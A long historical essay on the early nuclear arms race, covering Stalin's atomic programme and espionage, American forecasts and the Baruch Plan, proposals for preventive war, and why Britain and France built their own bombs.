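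Stalin didn't expect an American attack soon. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, write that Soviet leaders thought their country would most likely be the next target. But Stalin was demobilising his army and returning factories to civilian work throughout 1946 and 1947, which suggests he didn't fear imminent war. Holloway finds that Stalin expected the next great war in 15 to 30 years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. His immediate fear was that the United States would use its nuclear monopoly to dictate the terms of the peace.

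Stalin wanted his own bomb as soon as possible, and until he had it he wanted to show that the American one didn't frighten him. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, joked to his Soviet counterpart, Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling. Molotov conceded nothing, and Stalin, who thought any concession would bring further demands, urged him to show "complete adamancy". In terms of Jervis's spiral model, American strength made Stalin more obstinate, and his obstinacy helped convince Western governments that he was an aggressor.

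Holloway and Radchenko agree on most of the Soviet response but differ about how much the bomb impressed Stalin. Holloway calls Hiroshima a shock and says the bomb was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected. Radchenko thinks the shock was smaller, given how much Soviet leaders knew about the American project. In his view, Stalin doubted the bomb's military value and wanted it mainly as a mark of great-power status. The Soviet ambassador in Tokyo reported in September 1945 that the Japanese press had exaggerated the damage. Two months later, Stalin told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars.

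Those remarks are hard to interpret because a frightened leader who wanted to look calm would have said the same. Stalin's spending is better evidence that he took the bomb seriously, although it doesn't show whether he wanted the bomb more for security or for status.

Stalin did appear to retreat once. Soviet forces had orders to prepare for a 24 August landing on Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands. Truman refused on 18 August to accept a Soviet occupation there, and Stalin called off the landing on 22 August. Radchenko argues that he did so to protect his other gains and because he hoped to keep working with the United States, not because of the bomb. Even if the bomb was the reason, Stalin had signed the decree on the atomic project only two days earlier. A state can back down over territory while speeding up its weapons programme, so a territorial concession is poor evidence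 that it is about to give up the programme.

The Americans had already won the race to build the bomb, so Stalin was not trying to win it. Holloway writes that Stalin saw more danger in "the American monopoly of the bomb" than in the bomb itself, and a Soviet bomb would end that monopoly even if it came second. Scientists on the project thought similarly. Andrei Sakharov, who joined it to work on the hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, said he had believed the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. In terms of the contest models, coming second had a very high value.

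### Building a copy

Kurchatov pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium, as the Americans had. His experimental reactor, built from 450 tons of graphite and nearly 50 tons of uranium, achieved a sustained chain reaction on 25 December 1946. A year earlier, the government had already approved a site in the Urals for a much larger reactor to make plutonium for bombs. That reactor reached its full design power in June 1948. A plant to extract the plutonium opened that December, and one to turn it into bomb metal followed in February 1949. By the middle of 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for one bomb.

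Khariton led the design work at a secret laboratory set up in 1946, which moved to the village of Sarov. On 29 August 1949 his bomb exploded on a steel tower in the Kazakh steppe, with a yield of about 20 kilotons. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, but Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss that date, and then the date slipped again. The test came earlier than Americans had expected, but about two years behind the Soviet schedule.

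The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose this design because they were under pressure to be quick and had a detailed description of a bomb that worked. Holloway dates that description, which came from Fuchs, to June 1945, while Ord dates Fuchs's most detailed information to October. The Soviets would have built a simpler gun-type uranium bomb first if they had had the material, but enrichment problems kept them from producing any highly enriched uranium until 1951.

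Copying also made failure less likely, and the scientists had reason to fear failure. A story went round that Beria had a list of the punishments they would receive if the test went wrong. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but takes the story as a sign of how the scientists saw their position. After the explosion, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the Soviet one had looked the same.

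Estimates of how much time the spies saved range from about one to three years. Kovalchuk and colleagues say one year, and Ord says one to two. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that the spies saved roughly one and a half to three years. The lowest estimate comes from the institution with the most reason to credit Soviet scientists. The highest is also uncertain, because nobody knows which mistakes those scientists would have made on their own.

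Ord attributes the two-year estimate to the historian Richard Rhodes. Rhodes's main reason is that the Soviet Union learned of the plutonium route in March 1943, when it could otherwise have read about it in August 1945 in the Smyth Report, an official American account of the Manhattan Project published three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The estimate probably overstates the benefit of learning early, because Kurchatov's small laboratory could do little with the idea in the meantime. It couldn't make even traces of plutonium to study until it had a working cyclotron in September 1944.

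The stolen information also took work to use. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where it came from, so he passed it on as suggestions and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton's team rechecked everything in case Fuchs was wrong or the material was planted. The Soviet Union also still had to obtain uranium and build reactors. The test took place within weeks of the plutonium being ready, so its date seems to have depended more on the plutonium than on the design. If so, the most useful secrets were those that helped Kurchatov choose how to make plutonium and avoid mistakes in making it.

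He got one such secret from an American mistake. The first edition of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which products of the chain reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised from the omission that the problem mattered.

### Would Stalin have built the bomb without Hiroshima?

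Stalin would almost certainly have wanted his own bomb as long as the United States had one. Holloway concludes that he would have wanted it even if Truman had told him about the American bomb in advance, or had never tried to use it for diplomatic pressure. Stalin would still have counted the American bomb in the balance of power.

The rivalry and Soviet preparations for it began before the bombing. Soviet scientists were searching Germany for uranium in May 1945, and that summer Kurchatov chose the type of reactor that would make the plutonium. Stalin was also investing heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, because the war had shown him how far behind the Soviet Union was in scientific weapons. An atomic programme of some kind was part of the same policy. But before the bombing, the rivalry alone had led to a request for 400 more laboratory staff. The programme later took several hundred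 thousand workers, whom the ruined country could have used elsewhere.

Proof that the bomb worked removed one reason for holding back, and Ord thinks this helps to explain why the Soviet programme expanded immediately after Hiroshima. That proof would also have made it less risky to choose a site for the large reactor before the small one had run. This effect didn't depend on bombing a city, because the test in New Mexico had already shown that the bomb worked, and Stalin would have learned of the test from Truman and from his own spies. But Hiroshima gave him proof that he couldn't dismiss as disinformation.

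The bombings showed that the bomb worked, that one aircraft could destroy a city, and that the United States was willing to do it. By Holloway's account, Soviet leaders had known a great deal about the American project but had not grasped what the bomb would mean for relations between states. The bombings made that clear and persuaded Stalin that the weapon was aimed at him. They also seem to have eased some consciences, as Holloway says that Soviet scientists put the moral responsibility on the Americans, who had built the bomb first and used it.

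How much time Hiroshima saved the Soviet Union depends on when Stalin would otherwise have launched a crash programme. The old project was far too small to produce a bomb by 1949, and the large one took four years from decree to test. The table assumes that a crash programme would have taken four years whenever it started. Its dates are rough illustrations, not forecasts by historians.

| Supposed history | When the crash programme starts | First Soviet test |
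|---|---|---|
| What happened | August 1945 | August 1949 |
| The United States tests the bomb but doesn't use it, and Stalin acts on Truman's news | Summer or autumn of 1945 | 1949 |
| The same, but Stalin waits for public proof, such as the American tests of July 1946 | Summer of 1946 | 1950 |
| The same, but he puts rebuilding the country first for two years | Summer of 1947 | 1951 |

On these assumptions, the use of the bomb brought the Soviet test forward by between a few weeks and about two years. The low estimate assumes that the memoirs from Potsdam are reliable. The high estimate assumes that Stalin would have tolerated an American monopoly for two years after learning of it, which doesn't fit what else is known about him. Some preparatory work would also have continued during any delay, which would have shortened the four years. A gain of up to about a year therefore seems more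 likely than two, but the evidence can't rule out either.

The effect of the whole American programme was larger and is harder to estimate. If the United States had never built a bomb, Stalin would have faced no monopoly and had no proof that the weapon worked, and Fuchs could not have given Soviet physicists a working design from Los Alamos to copy. They were capable of building a bomb by themselves, and Stalin might have let them try at some point before the war he expected in the 1960s or 1970s, but he would have had much less reason to hurry.

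## Why did the American monopoly end after four years?

Before the first bomb exploded, several of the Americans closest to the project expected the monopoly to be short. They disagreed about whether it would last three years or twenty, and about how to use the time. The United States kept its methods secret, bought up uranium and proposed a system of international control that Stalin rejected. It never threatened to attack if he didn't stop building a bomb, and for most of the period it had too few bombs to make such a threat convincing.

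### The warnings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was convinced that the Soviet Union would do all it could to catch up, and he urged openness about the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill rejected the idea in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They agreed to treat the matter with the "utmost secrecy", according to the record enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

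Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, thought this was a mistake. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) cites two historians who believe that Roosevelt's "cavalier" faith in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly alarmed Bush and Conant. That month they told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. According to the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), they proposed exchanging all scientific information under an international body whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory or factory in the world.

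On 25 April 1945, Stimson told Truman that no other nation could build the bomb for some years, but that the United States almost certainly couldn't keep that position indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). Two days earlier, Groves had argued that the country's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). Both could be right, because a country can lose its monopoly and still have more and better bombs than anyone else.

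The most detailed warning came from seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in June that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. They also saw no hope of cornering the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was unlikely to have none. American industry could produce more bombs than any rival's, but they didn't think this would make the country safe, because an enemy with fewer bombs might be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, they expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They thought other nations might then take three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

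Franck and colleagues also advised that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start by not revealing the bomb, so that rivals would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that the weapon worked. Dissuasion requires the opposite, because rivals have to see how far behind they are. Soviet spies would have spoiled the plan, but Franck and colleagues were right that proof that the bomb worked would matter, and their estimate of three or four years was very close.

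### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson had at first hoped to use the bomb in negotiations. In May 1945 he compared the American position to a "royal straight flush" and called the bomb the "master card" of diplomacy, according to the diary entries that Burr describes. In July he was still looking for a way to use the head start to win political reform in Russia.

By 11 September Stimson had given up that hope. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he warned against negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He expected this to deepen Soviet distrust and prompt an all-out effort to build a bomb. He cared less about whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to succeed than about whether it would then be a willing partner. He proposed making a direct offer to Moscow, with British support. The United States would stop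 making bombs and impound those it had if Britain and the Soviet Union made matching commitments. He admitted that Stalin might cheat and get a bomb a little sooner.

In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson backed Stimson's proposal and pointed out that it didn't include telling the Russians how to make bombs. But Truman never made the offer. Byrnes's failure to intimidate Molotov in London that same month suggests that Stimson's prediction was sound. It is less clear that his proposal would have worked. The Soviet crash programme was already three weeks old, and if Holloway is right that Stalin would have wanted a bomb however the Americans behaved, a friendlier approach might have improved relations without stopping the programme.

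### How long did Americans think they had?

Forecasts made during the monopoly ranged from two years to never. Most of those below come from *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, a 2005 article by Steury, a member of the CIA's history staff.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | In 3 or 4 years (1947–48) |
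| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after a demonstration (1948–49) |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | In perhaps 6 years (1951) |
| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if it worked in complete secrecy (1960–65) |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | In perhaps 2 years (1947) |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In 5 years (1951) |
| The CIA's forerunner | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
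| CIA | December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948, repeated on 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet test took place five days after the CIA last repeated its forecast. Groves's forecast was much less accurate, though he knew more about building a bomb than almost anyone. He also kept changing his mind. In October 1945 he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need between 5 and 20 years, depending on how hard it tried.

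Groves was an engineer, and he regarded the factories as the real secret of the bomb. Executives from the companies that had built them agreed. One from Union Carbide said the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through very fine barriers. The executive expected the barriers alone to take five years. War on the Rocks reports that such testimony made Groves more confident. The estimate wasn't absurd, because the Soviets did have trouble with enrichment, but a plutonium bomb didn't require a gas diffusion plant.

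According to Gordin, Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviets down: too little uranium, ruined industry and a population in need of almost everything. But he underestimated how much Stalin would make that population give up. He also seems to have ignored espionage, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters. The physicists came closer because they respected their Soviet colleagues, though they hadn't foreseen Stalin's methods either. Not all physicists expected a quick Soviet success, however; Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that it was still a long way off.

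The CIA had better evidence about the Soviet bomb programme than it used. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts concluded in June 1947 that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors. But they trusted pre-war geological surveys, which led them to believe that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore for the reactors.

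These analysts thought the Soviets had, at most, a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. If the Soviets matched the American pace from June 1947, they could have a bomb by January 1950, which the analysts took as the earliest possible date. The American pace proved an accurate guide, although Steury criticises the CIA for using American experience as a timetable. The United States took two years and seven months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb, and the Soviet Union took two years and eight months. The forecast was about five months late because Kurchatov's reactor had first run in December 1946, six months before the analysts started counting. Their larger error was to treat January 1950 as the worst case and settle on 1953 as the likely date.

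Many forecasters also did not define what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile, and people who gave this forecast in 1945 were still giving it in 1948. Gordin sees similar vagueness in forecasts of AGI, though companies rather than armies now keep the secrets.

### Secrecy and uranium

Secrecy couldn't protect knowledge that foreign physicists already had, and Soviet spies obtained much of the rest. The US government had also published an outline of the project in the Smyth Report. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then restricted the sharing of atomic information so tightly that even Britain lost access.

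The secrecy did keep information from Americans. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the act's main author, asked whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. Few forecasters knew how much of the world's uranium Groves had acquired, and the agencies that tracked the Soviet programme didn't share all their information.

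Controlling uranium was more effective for a while. According to Gordin, the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American purchasing body, controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Ord puts its share of high-grade ore at about 90%. From April 1946, Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help produce uranium. The best ore in Western hands was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. Soviet mines therefore often had to dig 50 to 100 tons of ore for each ton of uranium, compared with at most two tons for a mine with the best ore.

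A shortage of uranium significantly slowed the Soviet programme, though nobody knows by how many months. But Stalin could make up for poor ore with labour, and uranium is common enough in low-grade ore that, as Ord argues, nobody could have controlled the supply for long.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Governments could use atomic energy only for safer purposes. If one seized a plant to make bombs, the others would see it and have time to respond.

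Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, after adding penalties for violators and a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states first sign a convention banning the bomb and destroy all existing bombs within three months of its coming into force. They would deal with controls separately, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. The Americans objected that, without inspection, they would be disarming on trust. Neither side gave way. That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union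 and Poland abstained. The plan needed Soviet consent and never took effect.

The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were partly propaganda but also had substance. Foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet mines and industry while the United States still had bombs and the Soviet Union had none. American allies would probably have had a majority on the authority, and without the veto Stalin couldn't have blocked its decisions. The Americans would still have known how to build a bomb after disarming, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop work before they learned how. But Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have given up their bombs first, with no way of knowing whether Kurchatov had stopped work.

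Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. In July 1946, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific and the Soviet Union kept building reactors. A better plan might have reduced the risk to each side, but there is little sign that Stalin would have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb. In terms of the worked example, an agreement could have persuaded him to stop only by making it much less frightening to have no bomb, and he had little reason to trust an American promise to do that.

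### A very small arsenal

The United States had few bombs to negotiate with. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official figures, and Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
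|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

On either count, the arsenal was far smaller than military planners wanted. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. Under the first joint war plan, drawn up in 1946, bombers were to drop 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. The United States then had about a dozen at most.

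Many of the American bombs weren't ready to use. The army had bomb parts but no trained teams to assemble them, and technical problems threatened to close part of the Hanford site, which made the plutonium. Truman didn't learn how bad things were until 1947. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that someone present when he was told recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

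Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the bombs. There were 46 of them, plus 19 from a later order, according to Fandom's military history wiki. The bombers couldn't reach most Soviet targets from the United States, and the air force couldn't yet refuel them in flight, so they needed bases in countries such as Britain. Navigators also lacked information about their targets. OFFTACKLE, a plan completed after the Soviet test, had 123 target areas, but the air force had enough information to attack only 60.

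Planners doubted that an atomic attack would win a war even if the bombers got through. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon completed the first systematic study of the question, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), known as the *Harmon Report*. It examined an attack on 70 cities with 28 million inhabitants. An earlier plan, TROJAN, had assigned 147 bombs to 70 cities, according to Rocky Flats Facts' *America’s Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*. The committee estimated that the first attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. It didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or leave its army unable to advance into Western Europe. It thought the bombing would unite most Soviet people and make them more willing to fight.

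### Why the monopoly didn't coerce

Byrnes came home from the London meeting disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. He had hoped that it would make Molotov more flexible over the peace treaties, but it was far too destructive for that. Molotov could safely assume that the United States wouldn't destroy Moscow over the government of Romania or Bulgaria. In October 1945 Byrnes told colleagues that he would urge Truman to delay talks on international control, according to OSTI.

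The Soviet Union also had a way to retaliate, because its army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so the United States needed the bomb to make up for its smaller army and had little leverage left to make demands.

In June 1948, during the American monopoly, Stalin blockaded the Western sectors of Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although they weren't among the aircraft modified to carry atomic bombs. Stalin didn't attack the airlift, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have made him more cautious, but the success of the airlift is enough to explain why he gave up. The bomb hadn't kept him from starting the crisis, and his own atomic programme continued throughout.

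The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but this is hard to test because CIA analysts consistently judged that Stalin didn't intend one. Deterring an invasion also only requires a rival to leave things as they are. To end the Soviet programme, the United States would have had to make Stalin shut down a secret project he considered vital, in a way outsiders could check.

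### Proposals for preventive war

Some people wanted to end the Soviet programme by force. In January 1946, Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let only firm allies have atomic weapons and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the following years that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. He hoped Stalin would yield, but was prepared for war if he didn't. In April 1948, Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have their cities razed. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the implosion bomb, also favoured striking early.

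Other prominent advocates spoke out only after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called publicly for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the White House disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

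Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, calling it a weapon of dictators. That April, NSC 68, a major review of American strategy, had advised against it on moral and practical grounds. It said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that atomic bombing alone probably would not make the Soviet leadership surrender. If it did not, the United States would have faced a long war in Europe, with allies whose territory was the likely battlefield.

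An attack limited to the atomic programme would have needed better intelligence than the United States had. Gordin writes that it had no agents on Soviet soil until 1949, when the CIA began parachuting them in, and that the Soviets immediately caught and shot most of them. Forecasts that a Soviet bomb was years away also made action seem less urgent. A strike to preserve the monopoly had to come before August 1949, but before that date the government believed that it probably had until 1953.

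### Did the United States ever press its advantage?

Someone who believes that a large lead makes rivals give up can fairly reply that the United States never used its lead. It sent most of its army home, built few bombs before 1948 and never gave Stalin an ultimatum about his programme. The four years show that the monopoly alone didn't make him stop, but they are weaker evidence of what he would have done if the United States had threatened him.

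The American arsenal was small partly by choice. Production rose quickly once the government made it a priority, and an earlier effort might have produced 50 bombs well before 1948. But the Soviet programme advanced as the American arsenal grew. The programme was easiest to stop in 1946, when the United States had only nine bombs. By the time Kurchatov finished making his plutonium in 1949, the United States had at most 170 bombs, but the Soviet bomb was nearly complete.

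To make a credible ultimatum, the United States would have needed not only bombs but also modified bombers at bases abroad, the host countries' consent and an army able to hold at least part of Western Europe. Stalin would have had to believe that Truman would kill millions of people in peacetime over a weapon the Soviet Union hadn't yet built. Unless inspectors were admitted to mines and factories across the country, Stalin could also have appeared to comply by closing a few laboratories and hiding the rest. Such inspection was much of what he refused under the Baruch Plan.

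Stalin might have given way to an ultimatum. He had called off the landing on Hokkaido, and in 1946 he withdrew his troops from northern Iran under Western pressure. But in those cases he gave up territory or influence he could do without, while an ultimatum would have confirmed his main reason for wanting a bomb. For him to stop willingly, the United States would have had to promise not to exploit his weakness afterwards, and he would have had to believe that promise from a government that had just threatened to destroy his cities.

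The Soviet Union would more likely have pretended to comply, or delayed, while continuing the work in secret. Defeat in a war could have ended the programme, but the United States would then have had to occupy the country or keep inspectors there for as long as it wanted the monopoly to last. Harmon's committee didn't think bombing alone would even force a surrender.

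## Did the American lead stop other states from building the bomb?

Britain, France and China all tested a bomb between 1952 and 1964, while the United States was still building up its arsenal. But far fewer states followed them than American leaders had feared. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, President John F. Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there might be as many as 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By 1975 six states had tested a nuclear explosive, and Israel had almost certainly built bombs without announcing it. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began working towards a bomb and then stopped. They stopped more because of their own politics, and what the United States could give them or take away, than because of how far ahead American weapons were.

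### Britain

Britain once led the field, and when the MAUD committee reported in July 1941, the American effort was no further along. A year later Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset". According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, he advised moving the design work and the people to the United States because of the project's scale and cost. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 merged the two efforts, with Britain as the junior partner. Britain therefore gave up its independent programme partly because a richer country was overtaking it, but it expected a share of the result.

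That expectation didn't last. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments chose to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. When the British raised the agreement in June, the Americans couldn't find their copy, apparently because someone had thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had something to do with naval guns.

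Congress then made cooperation illegal. It first rejected a bill the army supported because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator McMahon's alternative became the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. Brown, in a chapter for Harvard's Belfer Center, writes that McMahon's bill originally offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. While Congress debated it, the Canadian authorities exposed a spy ring that included a British physicist. Under the act Truman signed on 1 August 1946, anyone who passed on "restricted data", civilian or military, could face the death penalty. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

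The British began working towards a bomb before the act became law, so the act doesn't explain why they started. According to the British Academy, the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, told ministers on 28 August 1945 that Britain would have to answer an atomic attack on London with one on a large enemy city. That December his committee on atomic energy, GEN 75, authorised a reactor at Windscale to make plutonium. The chiefs of staff asked for atomic weapons in July 1946, and the Cabinet's defence committee agreed on 22 July, ten days before Truman signed the act.

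On 25 October 1946 the British cabinet committee GEN 75 discussed a uranium enrichment plant that would cost £30–40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, said that the recovering economy couldn't afford it. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and insisted on having the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". He said he didn't want any successor of his to be talked to as James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had just talked to him. An official who was present recalled these remarks for the BBC in 1982, but the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* points out that they don't appear in the minutes.

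The formal decision followed on 8 January 1947, when a new committee, GEN 163, held its only meeting and authorised work on atomic weapons. Attlee and five other ministers attended, but Dalton and Cripps did not. Attlee's governments later hid about £100 million of spending from Parliament.

American officials had tried to prevent this by arguing that a plant in Britain would be insecure and would conflict with the talks on international control, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), an account by official historians. Attlee refused to let them decide, although his government depended on a $3.75 billion American loan. He later explained that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation again, and that Britain couldn't take that risk before NATO existed. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, thought the decision was less calculated. She wrote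 that it "emerged" from general assumptions, including that a great power must have every major new weapon.

The American lead therefore pushed Britain towards building its own bomb, both by showing what a great power now needed and by leaving Britain dependent on a country that had just broken an agreement with it. In terms of the worked example, having no bomb looked worse to Attlee because nobody had promised to protect Britain. He wasn't trying to beat the Americans, so being years behind them was no reason to stop.

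The American lead in hydrogen bombs did not stop Britain from building its own. Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, and 29 days later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 10.4 megatons. In June 1954 the chiefs of staff told Churchill, prime minister again, that the Americans might start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union. They claimed that a hydrogen bomb would put Britain on equal terms with both powers. The Cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July. The first test, in May 1957, reached only 30% of its target yield, but a test that November yielded 1.8 megatons.

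Congress repealed the ban on weapons cooperation with Britain in June 1958. Quinlan, a former head of the defence ministry's civil service, says in *Introduction*, his essay on the Cabinet papers, that American policy changed after the tests had shown British technical competence. The tests can't be the whole explanation, because President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to seek the change on 24 October 1957, two weeks before the successful test and three weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Even so, becoming the third country to build the bomb had earned Britain help that it had earlier requested without success.

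Britain kept its warheads but gave up designing the missiles to carry them, because the United States was willing to sell it better ones. In April 1960 it cancelled its own long-range rocket, Blue Streak, and then arranged to buy an American missile, Skybolt. When the Americans cancelled Skybolt in December 1962, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell him Polaris missiles for submarines. In January 1963 the defence minister ruled out a British alternative after advice on how long it would take and how much it would cost.

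### France

French physicists also started early. Joliot-Curie's team filed three secret patents in 1939, including one on nuclear explosives, according to the French atomic agency's own history (CEA, 2025). But the Americans kept France out of the wartime project. General Charles de Gaulle founded the agency in October 1945, with Joliot-Curie as its scientific head.

France's first problem was getting uranium, because the mining company in the Belgian Congo that had worked with Joliot-Curie in the 1930s now supplied only the United States and its partners. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) shows that American intelligence concluded in July 1946 that France had no large deposits and couldn't start a serious atomic programme soon. But a first group of 50 prospectors had started training in Paris in December 1945. Later teams walked the country in lines,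 25 metres apart, taking a radiation reading every 5 metres. In November 1948 they confirmed a rich vein at La Crouzille, near Limoges. France had produced 60 tons of uranium by September 1952, and by 1955 the agency was calling it the largest producer in Western Europe. The Americans had underestimated France's uranium deposits, much as they had underestimated the Soviet Union's.

For several years nobody in charge of the French programme wanted a bomb. Joliot-Curie opposed nuclear weapons, and the government dismissed him in 1950 because he was a Communist and a peace campaigner. His successor, Francis Perrin, argued in 1951 against reactors that would produce plutonium, because the military might use it. But Félix Gaillard, the minister responsible, wanted civil nuclear power quickly. France lacked the knowledge, money and uranium for enrichment, so he chose plutonium in his five-year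 plan of 1952, which meant that France would have bomb material before any government had decided to make a bomb.

Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France began the decision process in 1954. Early in 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, decided in principle to build a plutonium bomb and test it in 1960, according to *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*. On 22 July 1958 the government set the test for the first quarter of 1960, and it took place in the Sahara on 13 February.

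Two humiliations shaped these choices. In May 1954 French forces surrendered at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. In November 1956 American and Soviet pressure forced France and Britain to stop their invasion of Egypt, after the Soviet prime minister threatened Paris and London with rockets. The historian Avner Cohen, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Postwar France*, calls the Egyptian crisis a major turning point. The process was already two years old, so the crisis can't have started it, but it gave supporters of the bomb a much better argument. France had been in NATO since 1949, and the alliance's guarantee hadn't helped it in a dispute with the United States, the guarantor.

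Britain suffered the same humiliation in Egypt and moved closer to the United States. France also hoped for American help. The Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)* summarises an American assessment that France would make its first test as sophisticated as possible to qualify under American law for information about weapons. If that assessment is right, one reason for France to build a bomb was to get the United States to share that information.

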